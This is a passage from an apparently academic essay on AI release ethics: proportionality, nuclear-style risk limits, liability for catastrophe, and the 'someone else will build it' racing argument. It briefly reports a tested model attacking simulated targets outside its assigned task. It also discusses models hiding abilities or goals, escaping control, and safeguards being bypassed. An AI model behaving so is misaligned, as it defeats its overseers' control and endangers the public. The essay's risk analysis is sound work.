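| No release | 0 | 0 |

The filtered release has the higher expected value, saving a net 26,000 lives compared with 20,000 for the full release. If no filter existed, the full release would have a higher expected value than no release.

Just war theory is stricter, because the victims of an attack would be bystanders, and saving three people for each one killed may not be enough. In an example that McMahan admits is artificially precise, one may kill five innocent people as a side effect of saving a hundred, but not six. At that ratio, saving 30,000 lives would justify only 1,500 deaths, so the full release fails. It would pass only if a death caused by a terrorist counted for at most 15% as much as one the company caused directly. The filtered release passes without any discount, since saving 27,000 lives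 would justify 1,350 deaths and the expected number is 1,000.

The company meets the conditions of double effect about the act, the intention and the means. Whether its reason is serious enough depends on the same weighing of lives as before. But even someone who thinks it is serious enough should reject the full release if she accepts the duty to minimise harm, because the filter would prevent 9,000 expected deaths from an attack, although 3,000 more patients would die.

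EU proportionality applies only when a regulator acts. If the regulator bans the model, the ban is suitable because it removes the added risk. It is also necessary in the legal sense, because the filter leaves 1,000 expected deaths and so is less effective. But the ban would prevent those 1,000 deaths by giving up a filtered model that would have saved 27,000 patients. If the patients' loss counts as part of the burden, the ban is clearly unbalanced, whereas an order to install the filter would probably pass.

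The tests give the most sharply different results if there is no filter. At McMahan's rate, and with little or no discount for the terrorist's role, the company would be wrong to release the model. Courts give regulators some discretion over complex technical questions, but a court might still strike down a ban that would sacrifice 30,000 patients to prevent 10,000 deaths, and the regulator then could not forbid the release.

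The two kinds of proportionality are compatible because just war theory requires whoever endangers others to justify doing so, while EU law requires the authority that restricts others to justify the restriction. A company that got the ban struck down in court would have shown that the ban was excessive, but not that the release was right.

### Who gains and who dies

The patients whom the drugs would save and the people whom an attack would kill are mostly different people. McMahan thinks this matters because killing people is worse than letting them die. He also thinks killing people is worse than preventing them from being saved. In one of his examples, an air strike saves twenty civilians and kills ten enemy soldiers who also work as medics. Ten other civilians then die because the medics can't operate on them. He judges this strike proportionate, although it would be wrong if the bombs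 themselves killed ten civilians.

By the same reasoning, a regulator that delays the drug model prevents the company from saving patients, which is less serious than killing them. This challenges the common assumption in expected-value calculations that a death from delay counts as much as a death from the technology.

But the company can reasonably reply that it wouldn't kill anyone directly either. It would only make it easier for a terrorist to do so. It is far from obvious that accidentally making a murder easier is worse than knowingly blocking a rescue, especially if the rescue would save more people.

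### When one side has no limit

Suppose one attack in a thousand would escalate and kill all eight billion people. This adds 0.01 × 0.001 × 8 billion = 80,000 expected deaths to the full release, eight times the original figure. If the fraction is instead one in a million, the addition is only 80. Nobody could say with confidence which fraction is closer to the truth, so the problem of tiny probabilities also arises here.

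Supporters of a release can claim larger benefits in the same way. Hurka accepts that if a war really ended all war forever, this would count massively in its favour, however distant the result. Developers who expect AI to end disease or ageing can claim a benefit of similar size. When both sides can make such claims, it is unclear what harm would count as "excessive".

It may be better to set a separate risk threshold for extinction and apply proportionality only to releases that stay below it. People can then compare harms and benefits of roughly similar size. This doesn't make the threshold any easier to choose, but it means that a speculative cure for ageing can't be used to justify exceeding it.

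### Narrower and later releases

Necessity requires a developer to ask whether a narrower or later release would do the same good with less risk. The drug company could install the filter, or offer the full model only to licensed laboratories. Neither option would do exactly the same good, so on a strict reading of necessity the company could ignore both. McMahan rejects that reading and thinks a defender may have to choose a method that is slightly less likely to succeed if it would spare bystanders a lot of harm.

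A developer also can't show that its release is proportionate by comparing it with something worse it might have done. McMahan points out that if a state would otherwise commit genocide, almost any war it fought instead would seem proportionate by comparison.

The search for alternatives could go on forever. Walzer complained that a state can never reach the last resort, because it could always hold another meeting or send another diplomatic note. Similarly, a critic of AI could always ask for one more test. Hurka addresses this by judging each alternative by the same standard as the original proposal, including its drawbacks and its chance of working.

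Suppose the drug model's benefits arrive evenly over the ten years. Delaying the filtered version by six months would result in 1,350 more deaths, and even if the company used the time to eliminate the remaining risk, it would prevent only 1,000 expected deaths. The delay would be a mistake unless causing a death is worse than failing to prevent one, as McMahan believes. Delaying the full version by six months would result in 1,500 more deaths, but would be worthwhile if it reduced the added risk by more than 0.15 percentage points.

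### Discipline or guesswork

Some people think that judgements of proportionality are only opinions presented as measurements. McMahan reports that Walzer, in a 2023 defence of Israel's war in Gaza, called such judgements either expressions of emotion or propaganda.

One of Hurka's examples supports the sceptics, though he is not one himself. After the Gulf War of 1991, critics claimed that UN sanctions had killed 500,000 Iraqi children, while defenders blamed Saddam Hussein, who could have prevented many of the deaths. Hurka says the sanctions may have been entirely unobjectionable or grossly disproportionate, depending on how much one discounts the deaths for Saddam's choices, and he knows of no argument that settles the matter. In the drug case, too, the verdict on the full release depends on whether a death at a terrorist's hands counts for more or less than 15%, and nobody could defend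 a figure that exact. Even for evaluations, where the stakes are lower, Mougan and colleagues concede that the final balance requires a value judgement.

A vague standard of proportionality can still decide clear cases. Killing a man to avoid a pinch is clearly excessive, and so is risking a million deaths to make a chatbot slightly funnier. A company that has to defend a release as proportionate must also say what good it expects and why a safer version wouldn't do, instead of simply announcing that the benefits outweigh the risks. Outsiders can then check its answers.

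Rough numbers are more useful for choosing between two versions of a release than for deciding whether to release anything. The filter prevents nine tenths of the expected deaths from an attack but leads to the deaths of 3,000 patients, so it saves lives on balance if the full model would cause more than about 3,300 expected deaths from an attack. The company estimated 10,000, so the filter would still be the right choice if that estimate were nearly three times too high. If it were ten times too high, the filter would prevent 900 deaths and lead to 3,000, and the company should remove it.

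## Residual risk and residual harm

The drug company's filter reduces the expected deaths from an attack from 10,000 to 1,000. Risk managers call the danger before any safeguards the inherent risk, and the danger that remains afterwards the residual risk. No safeguard is perfect, so somebody has to decide how low the residual risk must be. If an attack does happen, the deaths are residual harm, whether the decision was reasonable or reckless. The company may owe the victims' families something even if it did nothing wrong.

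### Tolerable risk

British nuclear regulators are unusually explicit about how much risk may remain. After chairing the public inquiry into the Sizewell B power station, Sir Frank Layfield recommended that the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) publish guidelines on tolerable risk. HSE (1988) did so, and the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) still uses the scheme they set out.

ONR's *Risk-informed regulatory decision-making* (2024) describes three regions of risk. Risks in the highest region are unacceptable except in extraordinary circumstances. Those in the lowest are broadly acceptable, and inspectors don't normally press for further reductions. Most nuclear work falls in between, where a risk is tolerable only if the operator has made it as low as reasonably practicable. ONR says that "tolerability does not mean acceptability". People tolerate a risk for some benefit, while keeping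 it under review and reducing it further when they can.

The test of what is reasonably practicable comes from a 1949 case against the National Coal Board. An operator must adopt a safety measure unless the money, time or trouble it requires is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove. The UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation has no formula for gross disproportion, but for high risks it starts from a factor of ten. If a measure would prevent £1 million of expected harm, for example, the operator should normally be willing to spend up to £10 million on it.

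The duty applies in all three regions, so an operator can't refuse a cheap improvement just because the risk is already low. The boundaries between the regions are mostly ONR policy, not law, and inspectors use them to decide where to spend their time.

An AI regulator could borrow this test, but would have to be careful when a safeguard itself leads to deaths. The regulator could reasonably make a company spend $10 million to spare the public $1 million of harm, but letting ten patients die to prevent one death in an attack would be much harder to justify. The factor of ten should therefore apply to what the company gives up, such as sales, and not to the patients who lose a treatment.

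ONR may close sites that are already above the limit, but closing a store of hazardous material leaves the material in place. In that case, the operator may continue if it cannot practicably reduce the risk quickly and has a plan to reduce it later. A developer that has published its model for anyone to download is in a similar position. It can no longer switch off the copies, so a limit on such a model is useful only before release.

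### What the nuclear figures measure

ONR's boundaries for accidents are yearly probabilities:

| Result of accidents at a site | Unacceptable above | Broadly acceptable below |
|---|---|---|
| A particular person dies | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in a million |
| 100 or more people die | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 million |

The first row gives the chance that one person, on or off the site, will die from radiation exposure caused by an accident at the site. ONR usually considers a hypothetical person with the greatest exposure, such as someone who lives at the site's boundary. The second row gives the chance that accidents at the site will kill at least 100 people, immediately or eventually.

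Ziosi and colleagues describe the figures in the first row as risks of death "per plant-year", which makes them sound like the chance of a fatal accident at a plant. ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026), a draft for consultation, also uses the same two numbers for individual facilities, but there they mark how often a facility may have accidents that could give someone off the site more than 1,000 millisieverts of radiation. That dose is enough to cause radiation sickness, but it doesn't always kill.

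The draft keeps all four figures in the table. It renames the lower boundary the "regulatory focus level" to make clear that inspectors use it to decide where to focus and that it is not a target for operators. The figures may still change, since ONR's *Consultation Document* (2026) states that an update will follow a government panel's report on how much nuclear risk is tolerable.

The first row gives a strange result when applied to human extinction. If AI had a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone this year, each person's risk would be one in a million, which is at the edge of broadly acceptable. The second row is stricter, but it sets the same limit for an accident that kills 100 people as for one that kills eight billion. A rule that allowed the same number of expected deaths for accidents of any size would be much stricter still. ONR's upper limit for 100 deaths allows 0.001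 expected deaths a year. Under such a rule, the highest allowed annual chance would be one in a billion for an accident that killed a million people, and about one in eight trillion for extinction.

Published estimates of AI risk far exceed these limits. The Delphi panel's 12% chance of a catastrophe within five years is roughly 2.5% a year, or 2,500 times the upper limit in the second row. That estimate covers AI systems worldwide and includes some catastrophes that would cause financial losses rather than deaths. But even if the risk were divided equally among a hundred systems, each system's share would be 25 times the limit.

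Under ONR's draft, operators should show that the worst accidents, those with a large or early release of radiation, are either physically impossible or extremely unlikely, and in the second case they should be highly confident of this. A low estimate alone is not enough. The physicists who studied atmospheric ignition were trying to show that it was physically impossible, but AI developers don't have an argument of that kind.

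### Why the method is hard to transfer

Nuclear engineers estimate the risk of a disaster by combining the probabilities of the smaller failures that could lead to it. Suppose a reactor overheats only if two pumps both fail, and each has a 1% chance of failing when needed. If they fail independently, the chance of overheating is 0.01 × 0.01, or one in 10,000. Jackson and colleagues trace the large-scale use of this method to a 1975 American reactor study. They think it suits AI poorly, because engineers have to know in advance how a system can fail, and a general-purpose system can fail in ways nobody has thought of.

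AI safeguards may also fail together. Suppose a model and a separate filter each stop 99% of dangerous requests. If they failed independently, one dangerous request in 10,000 would get through. But wording that gets past the model may also get past the filter. If half the requests that get past the model also get past the filter, one in 200 gets through, fifty times as many.

The nuclear figures also exclude sabotage. ONR doesn't estimate the probability of an attack by an "intelligent adversary", who, unlike faulty equipment, can plan around the defences. Inspectors instead consider what the government knows about the threat, how attractive and vulnerable the target is, and how much harm an attack could do. Many of the feared AI catastrophes involve terrorists or hackers, and in others the AI system itself works against the people trying to control it. ONR's example therefore gives little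 support for a precise probability limit on either kind of catastrophe.

### Acceptable risk in AI law

Article 9 of the EU's AI Act applies to systems the Act classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants. Providers must reduce the dangers until they can judge the residual risk acceptable, though the Act doesn't specify what level is acceptable. They must judge both the risk from each hazard and the overall risk of the system. The overall judgment matters because ten small risks may be too much together.

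Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, argue that no major AI framework defines acceptable risk in measurable terms. In aviation, by contrast, a critical function such as flight control must have no more than a one-in-a-billion chance of failing per hour. They propose separating the value judgement from the technical question. A public authority would openly choose the acceptable failure rate for an AI system, and statisticians would then test whether the system meets it.

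The tests were demonstrated on an automatic braking system, where what counts as a failure is fairly clear. The authority would also have to specify the conditions under which the system must work, but a general-purpose system has no limited set of conditions. The tests also don't cover deliberate attacks.

Very low failure rates are hard to confirm by testing alone. To be 95% confident that a system fails less than once in a million uses, a tester needs about three million trials that resemble real use, with no failures. Levy and Perl need far fewer trials because they assume that the system's errors follow a regular statistical pattern. That assumption may be reasonable for brakes in varying weather, but not for a model that behaves well until it has a chance to escape.

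The EU's code for general-purpose models lets the companies that sign it decide how much risk is acceptable, but requires a safety margin. Ziosi and colleagues explain that the margin must allow for abilities a model gains after testing, for tests that fail to show what it can do, and for users who get around its safeguards. A company may express its estimate of the risk as a probability or as a word such as "moderate" or "critical".

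### Capabilities in place of probabilities

In practice, most companies use capability thresholds instead of limits on risk. Ziosi and colleagues object that these thresholds leave out the circumstances that determine how much harm would follow. Suppose two models are equally good at attacking power grids. Only fifty engineers vetted by the developer can use the first, while anyone can download the second. Both cross the same threshold, but the second is far more dangerous.

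Developers have a reasonable defence for testing a model's capabilities instead of estimating the probability of harm. They can test whether a model can write working attack software, but they can't measure the probability that someone will use it to black out a country. And if a model really lacks an ability that some disasters require, they can rule out those disasters without estimating any probabilities.

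This defence no longer works once a model has the ability. The company must then rely on its safeguards, and it needs some idea of how often they will fail. Ziosi and colleagues find that companies often omit the safety margin and say little about how they would judge the combined risk from several dangers. When a model crosses a threshold, some companies promise to stop development or withhold the model, while others add protections and continue. Aviation is more consistent because the American regulator, not each manufacturer, decides how often catastrophic failures may occur.

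### One limit for everyone

Scott Aaronson sets his "Faust parameter" at a 2% risk of extinction from AI development as a whole. Häggström won't name his own figure, but says it is far below the current risk, which he puts in double-digit percentages.

He warns against applying the 2% limit separately to each model because the risks compound. If each release carries a 2% risk and the risks are independent, humanity's chance of surviving *n* releases is 0.98<sup>*n*</sup>, which falls to 49% after 35 releases, even if no company exceeds the limit.

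However, the risks may not be independent. Suppose there is a 2% chance that every powerful AI system will turn against humans, and a 98% chance that none will. The total risk from 35 releases is still 2%, and surviving the first is strong evidence that the others are safe. In practice, the risks are probably only partly independent. Systems built by similar methods share some dangers, but a more capable model may do things that its predecessors could not.

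Häggström's objection suggests a single risk budget for all developers. If they expected 35 equally dangerous releases with independent risks, a total risk of 2% would allow each release about 0.06%, or one in 1,700. ONR can set its limits site by site because power stations at opposite ends of the country mostly endanger different people, which isn't true of AI systems that could kill everyone.

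A risk budget would be harder to enforce than a fishing quota. Officials can weigh a catch, but a release that carried a 1% risk and went well looks the same as one that carried no risk. Every developer would gain by underestimating its share of the risk, so someone else would have to make the estimates. The budget would have to include models that companies use only internally, since those can escape too.

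In some industries, an operator may offset a new risk by reducing another by at least as much. An AI developer might similarly be allowed to release a new model if it withdraws an old one that is at least as risky. Offsetting can be unfair if it makes one town safer and another more dangerous. But extinction threatens everyone, so the people who bear the new risk also benefit from the reduction.

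The budget also needs a time limit. Allowing 2% every decade would add up to 18% over a century. If 2% had to last the whole century, developers could use about 0.02% a year, or one in 5,000. Each person's yearly risk of death would still be twice the level that ONR considers unacceptable from accidents at a nuclear site.

Developers may reply that most of the danger will come in a short period, after which AI will make the world safer. Nuclear operators sometimes face a similar choice, for example when they must break open an old container to remove the waste. ONR's draft allows a temporary increase in risk if the operator can justify it and stay in control. But the operator may not justify the increase only by its short duration or by averaging the risk over many years, and inspectors should be wary if the operator keeps extending the period.

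### Two judgements in September 2026

On 1 September 2026, OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra Critical for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, the first of its models to reach that level. It began releasing the model two days later. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests, and Axios reported that only a small group of testers would have access to the model's full abilities.

Britain's AI Security Institute tested a version of Astra before the release, with OpenAI's cyber filters switched off. According to The Next Web, the model attacked simulated targets outside its assigned task in 29.2% of runs. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so in 6.3%.

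This is independent evidence of what Astra may do without some of its protections, so it mainly concerns the inherent risk. Judging the residual risk would also require knowing how often the filters fail and what the testers with full access could do by mistake. A filter that screened only for dangerous requests would offer little protection against an attack that nobody requested.

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 the same month and rated its misalignment risk, the danger that it would pursue goals its developers did not intend, as "low". That word alone is too vague to compare with ONR's limits or Aaronson's 2%. A one-in-a-thousand chance of losing a file is low, but the same chance of losing civilisation is extremely high. The rating would be more useful with a range of probabilities, a description of the worst harm it covers, and an outside check of the evidence. Häggström's worry about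 models that hide their abilities is especially relevant here, because a badly misaligned model might also hide its goals.

### When a permissible decision ends badly

Suppose a developer has done everything right. It tested its model, added safeguards, stayed within a limit the public had approved, and shared the benefits fairly. A rare failure of the model then kills twelve hospital patients. If deploying the model was permissible, the developer may seem to have nothing to answer for.

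Bernard Williams argued in his 1965 paper *Ethical Consistency* that when two moral claims conflict and a person rightly acts on the stronger, the weaker one doesn't disappear. Someone who breaks a promise to visit a friend because she must take a stranger to hospital has acted well, but she still owes the friend an apology. Philosophers call what is left over a moral remainder.

In *Moral Luck*, Williams described a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. The driver will feel worse than any bystander, and people would think badly of him if he didn't. He will probably also want to do something for the family. A company can't feel regret, but its managers can, and the company can show the same concern in what it tells victims' families and does for them.

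Michael Walzer went further in a 1973 article on dirty hands. He imagined a politician who orders the torture of a rebel leader to find bombs hidden in apartment buildings across the city. Walzer thought the politician might be right to give the order but would still be guilty of a serious wrong. He wanted leaders to feel that guilt, and he admired the assassins in a play by Albert Camus who accept execution for a killing they believe was justified.

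It makes sense to call the politician's act both right and wrong if it was the best available option and still violated the prisoner's rights, though critics find this contradictory. The developer in the hospital case is more like the lorry driver, because it exposed the patients to a risk it was allowed to impose. Officials who locked up a laboratory's innocent staff without trial to stop a catastrophe would have dirty hands.

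An AI executive might find Walzer's idea of dirty hands flattering, since he can see himself as bearing guilt for the good of others. But Walzer's politician faces an emergency in which every option involves doing wrong. A company that takes a risk to increase its sales can't claim to be in that position, because it could decline the risk.

### Acknowledgement, repair and compensation

The developer owes the hospital's patients and their families an explanation of what happened and what it knew beforehand. It should also compensate them, help survivors who have lasting injuries, and withdraw or repair the model so that nobody else dies the same way.

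Paying for damage doesn't have to be an admission of fault. In 1905, a storm trapped a steamship at a dock in Duluth, Minnesota. The crew kept the ship tied up, replacing the ropes as they wore through, and the waves threw it against the dock. The state's supreme court later held that the crew had acted prudently, but that the owners still had to pay $500 for the damage because they had saved their ship at the dock owner's expense.

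The same reasoning supports strict liability for AI, under which victims don't have to prove that the developer was careless. Under negligence law, a developer that took reasonable care usually pays nothing, so the victims bear the losses from a decision that benefited others. Strict liability would burden useful products more heavily, and some might never reach the market. But a product whose benefits can't cover the harm it does may not be worth selling.

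### Harms too large for a court

None of this works for a large enough disaster. At the $10 million per life used in American policy, an AI accident that killed a million people would do $10 trillion of damage. A company worth $1 trillion could pay only a tenth of that before it went bankrupt.

This affects the company's behaviour before any accident. Suppose its system has a 1% chance of causing the disaster. The expected harm is $100 billion, but the company can lose no more than its own value, so its expected loss is only $10 billion. It would lose money by spending $20 billion to eliminate the danger, even though the public would gain five times that amount.

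Other disasters could leave no one able to bring a claim. Extinction would kill everyone who could claim, award or pay compensation. People living under a permanent AI-supported tyranny would have no independent court to hear their claims. If AI slightly increased the rate of a common disease, the victims might never know that they had a claim.

A promise to pay for any harm therefore can't justify such risks. If a developer is allowed to endanger people only when it can compensate them, it isn't allowed to risk harm for which it could never compensate them. If its permission rests on something else, such as a vote, it still has to meet its obligations to the victims before the disaster, because it may not be able to afterwards.

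### Insurance and payment in advance

Governments could require developers to carry insurance, as many do for drivers. This would help most with small companies that have dangerous products and little money. Insurers would also have a reason to inspect the systems and charge careful developers less.

In the earlier example, a policy for another $1 trillion would double what the victims could recover. A fair premium would be at least 1% of the policy's value, or $10 billion. Added to the company's own expected loss, this would make the $20 billion safeguard just about worth buying. But insurers probably could not provide so much cover, and even if they did, $8 trillion of the damage would remain unpaid. Insurers would also struggle to set a price, since they have no record of past AI catastrophes and one failure could affect all their customers at once.

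The legal scholar Gabriel Weil addresses the remaining risk in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). He supports strict liability and compulsory insurance. If an AI system caused a smaller harm in a way that showed it could have caused an uninsurable catastrophe, he would also let courts add punitive damages for the risk of that catastrophe.

Suppose a system has a one-in-10,000 chance of causing $10 trillion of uninsurable harm, which is an expected loss of $1 billion. If the same weakness is expected to cause five smaller accidents, the court should add $200 million to the damages for each. The developer would then expect to pay for the whole risk and so have a reason to reduce it. Weil would put more of the added damages on cases where preventing the small accident would also have made the catastrophe less likely.

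The proposal has the advantage of making developers pay while there are still courts to collect the money. But it only works if smaller accidents happen first. If a system had only a one-in-ten chance of causing one, the damages would have to be $10 billion. The developer would never pay anything if the system caused no accidents before it took control.

Courts would also have to estimate the probability of catastrophe. If one expert put it at one in 10,000 and another at one in 100, the award could be $200 million or $20 billion. American law is a further obstacle, because the Supreme Court has said that punitive damages of ten or more times the compensation will rarely be constitutional. An accident that did $1 million of harm could hardly support an award of $200 million unless legislators or judges changed the rules.

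Weil's damages also do more to deter developers than to compensate the people those developers endanger. If the money goes to whoever suffered the small accident, the rest of the public gets nothing for the risk it bore. A government could instead charge developers before release and divide the money among everyone exposed. It would not have to wait for a small accident, but it would need the same uncertain estimates.

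Compensating everyone for a 1% risk of extinction would cost $800 trillion, which is impossible. For a risk of one in 10,000, the cost would be $8 trillion, still more than any developer could afford. For a risk of one in a million, it would be $80 billion, or $10 per person. A very rich company might be able to pay that, and halving the risk before release would save it $40 billion.

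## The argument that someone else will build it

A developer that could never compensate the people it endangers has another defence. It can say that they would face the danger anyway, because some other company would build the system. In steps, the argument is:

1. Someone will build the system whether or not we do.
2. If we build it, we add little to the total risk, or we reduce it.
3. So we may build it.

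The second step combines two claims. A company may say that it makes no difference, because a rival would expose the public to the same risk, or that it makes the outcome safer, because it is more careful than the rival. The first claim would allow a company to be as reckless as everyone else, and the second is true only if the company actually is more careful.

### Making no difference

A thief who takes an unlocked bicycle can't defend himself by saying that another thief would have taken it by evening, and he has to give it back even if that's true.

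The British philosopher Jonathan Glover examined such defences in a 1975 paper, *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It*. He imagined a hundred bandits raiding a village where a hundred people are each about to eat a bowl of a hundred beans. If each bandit eats one villager's lunch, each has plainly done harm. Suppose instead that each bandit takes one bean from every bowl. Nobody could notice the loss of a single bean, so every bandit says he has hurt no one, yet the villagers go hungry. Glover answered that each bandit has done a hundredth of the total harm, which is as bad as stealing one lunch. By the same reasoning, a company can't excuse a model that weakens public trust a little by saying it is only one of a hundred such models.

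The example doesn't cover a case where another bandit would have replaced anyone who stayed at home. Derek Parfit discussed a closer case in *Reasons and Persons*. Two people shoot a man at the same moment, and either bullet alone would have killed him. Neither shooter made a difference, but if that meant neither acted wrongly, nobody would have wronged him. Parfit concluded that an act can be wrong because it is one of a set of acts that together harm someone, even if it does no harm by itself. Two companies that release equally dangerous systems are in a similar position.

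Each shooter should put down her gun even if the victim will die anyway, because firing does no good that could justify her part in the killing. A company may answer that its system, unlike a bullet, will also cure diseases. But if a rival would release an equally dangerous system, it would presumably release an equally useful one. If the company discounts the harm that would have happened without it, it must also discount the benefit that would have happened without it, which leaves mostly its own profit.

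### Why each company races

Suppose four companies must each decide whether to race ahead or hold back. A company that races gains 10. Each company that races also creates a danger that lowers every company's payoff by 4, including its own. The table shows one company's payoff.

| Other companies that race | This company holds back | This company races |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 6 |
| 1 | −4 | 2 |
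| 2 | −8 | −2 |
| 3 | −12 | −6 |

Whatever the others do, a company is better off by 6 if it races. So all four race and get −6 each, although each would have got 0 if they had all held back. None of them has misjudged its own interests. But each company that gains 6 by racing lowers the combined payoff of the other three by 12, and when all four race, a member of the public, who earns nothing from the race, loses 16. This is a form of the prisoner's dilemma, and Häggström compares the AI companies to players who always make the selfish choice in it. A company can't use the table to argue that its racing makes no difference, because every company that races adds to the danger.

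Now suppose the first company to race creates the whole danger and later ones add nothing, so everyone loses 12 if any company races. A company that races alone gets 10 − 12 = −2, so it would rather hold back. But if another company races, holding back gives it −12 and racing gives it −2. Each company will therefore race only if it expects another to. If all four expect this, they all race, and their expectations turn out to be correct. A bank run works the same way, since depositors who fear that others will empty the bank hurry to withdraw their own money first.

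In this second case, the argument's first premise is true only because the companies believe it. A company that holds back alone may achieve nothing, so racing isn't obviously wrong. But its rivals' plans depend partly on its own, so it can't treat them as fixed. Nor can it claim that it had no choice unless it has offered to hold back if they do. It should find out whether they would, make that offer, and let outsiders check that it keeps its word.

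Governments can also change the incentives. Karpf (2026) argues in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that nothing about the future of AI is inevitable, because regulation rewards some uses of a technology and punishes others. The usual reply is that American rules wouldn't stop China. Häggström answers that China's leaders are unlikely to want to destroy the world any more than America's do. That is a good reason to think China might agree to limits on the most dangerous systems, but it is less reassuring to people who fear what a dictatorship would do with an AI it could control.

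### Making it safer

The claim to make things safer is harder to dismiss. Suppose the taxi passengers have to jump the bridge whoever drives, and the only alternative to the current driver has a 2% chance of crashing. If the current driver has a 1% chance, he does them a favour by driving, and they would probably agree to it.

Dario Amodei makes the fullest case for a careful AI company in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He argues that the risk depends heavily on how developers train a model, what safeguards they add, and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong. He therefore rejects the comparison to rolling "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster. He says a careful company can publish its methods for others to use, and its AI may help defend people against systems built carelessly. If it stayed out, it would leave the technology to others, perhaps including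 authoritarian states. Amodei says Anthropic would stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely.

He also says that one company can improve the rest, which he calls a race to the top. When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks the recruit to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few such messages, he says, those companies become much more interested in the practice. Some independent evidence of imitation comes from a footnote in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which says that two kinds of safety report the company had adopted parallel Anthropic's policy.

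However, a new AI company rarely replaces a rival. In the taxi example, this would be like requiring the passengers to survive the jump in both cars. If the two risks are independent, the chance of disaster is 1 − (0.98 × 0.99), or about 3%, compared with 2% with the first driver alone. The careful company therefore lowers the total risk only if it makes its rivals safer.

When a company has many rivals, it needs only a small influence on each to offset the risk it adds. If five companies each carry an independent 2% risk, the total risk is 9.6%. A sixth company with a 1% risk lowers the total if it persuades the others to cut their risks to just under 1.8% each. But if its competition makes them hurry, and their risks rise to 2.2%, the total is 11.4%. So whether the sixth company makes the world safer depends on changes of a fifth of a percentage point in the other companies' risks. Nobody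 can measure such small changes, and the company has a strong interest in believing that it lowers its rivals' risks.

Amodei writes that a leading company has more influence on the others, "but being ahead also accelerates the field". Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic encourages its rivals to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety. He thinks this is a bad trade-off because even the best current safety practices are badly inadequate. Amodei also says that a company can improve the others without being first, which weakens the case for leading.

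The industry's history also supports the critics. According to Häggström, DeepMind's founders wanted to create superintelligence for everyone's benefit, OpenAI's founders partly distrusted DeepMind, and the founders of Anthropic and xAI distrusted OpenAI. Each new company could believe it would be safer than the last, but it also added to the competition.

### Marginal risk and its baseline

Companies and regulators use a more formal version of the argument when they assess marginal risk, the risk that a system adds to a baseline. The result depends on which baseline they choose.

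Suppose biological attacks would kill 1,000 people a year on average without AI, and 1,500 with the models already on sale. Two companies are about to release stronger models. Either model alone would raise the figure to 1,900, and both together to 2,000. A regulator forbids any release that adds more than 200 expected deaths a year.

| Baseline for the first company's model | Deaths at baseline | Deaths with the model | Marginal risk |
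|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1,000 | 1,900 | 900 |
| Models already on sale | 1,500 | 1,900 | 400 |
| Those models and the rival's new one | 1,900 | 2,000 | 100 |

The model passes only when the company includes its rival's model in the baseline. The rival can pass by doing the same with the company's model. Like Parfit's shooters, each company can then defend its own action by pointing to the other's, even though the two releases together add 500 deaths.

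The baseline also rises over time. If a company releases a model every six months, and each one adds 100 deaths a year to the total from all earlier models, no single release breaks the limit, but after ten years 2,000 more people are dying each year.

Marginal risk is still the right measure in some cases. If people have already downloaded a dangerous model that nobody can recall, forbidding an equally dangerous one may save very few lives. A rival's model is a much weaker comparison if the rival could still withdraw it, or is releasing it only because it expects the first company to release its own. A second model also makes the situation harder to reverse, because withdrawing only one of the two would prevent just 100 deaths. Judging whether the industry as a whole treats the public acceptably requires a comparison with a world without its products.

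OpenAI uses both fixed and moving baselines. To decide whether a model is dangerously helpful to someone making a known biological weapon, it compares the model with the tools available in 2021, so a rival's release can't make the model look harmless. But when its advisers judge whether the safeguards are good enough, they also consider the risk from other companies' models.

### What companies promise if a rival is careless

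The framework also allows OpenAI to adjust its safeguards if another developer builds or releases a system with similarly dangerous abilities and weaker protection. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the adjustment publicly and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism when OpenAI introduced it.

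These conditions are stricter than the critics' summary, "they did it first", but they protect the public least when the rival is least careful. Suppose OpenAI's model refuses 99% of dangerous requests and a rival's equally capable model refuses only half. A terrorist whom OpenAI turns away can go to the rival, so OpenAI could argue that refusing only 60% would add little to the overall risk, and it would still be the more careful of the two. If every company had such a clause, the least careful one would set the standard for the rest.

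The clause may not last. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August 2026 because its models were approaching or reaching the critical thresholds the document describes.

Anthropic had made a stronger promise, to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but removed it from its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. This is understandable, since a pause by one company may only put a less careful one ahead. But if every company adopted this policy, none would pause in a close race, when the pressure to neglect safety would be greatest.

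### The calls for pacing

In September 2026 the heads of several companies said they wanted to go more slowly. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposed that companies take enough time to make each model safe. He thought a pause would have achieved little in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them, but that an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk. Anthropic committed to giving outside evaluators the same access as its employees. No company could take Amodei's other two steps alone: common limits among companies in democratic countries and an agreement with authoritarian governments.

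Sam Altman agreed with the call for pacing and promised that OpenAI would admit evaluators too. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, wrote "Dario is right", and The Business Times' *If AI has a one-in-five chance of destroying us* reports that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called it the right path. These replies count against the claim that rivals will race no matter what anyone else does. But they were easy to make, and Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that neither Altman nor Musk endorsed the whole plan. Musk also thought research was unlikely to slow, though companies could withhold new abilities from the public. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins".

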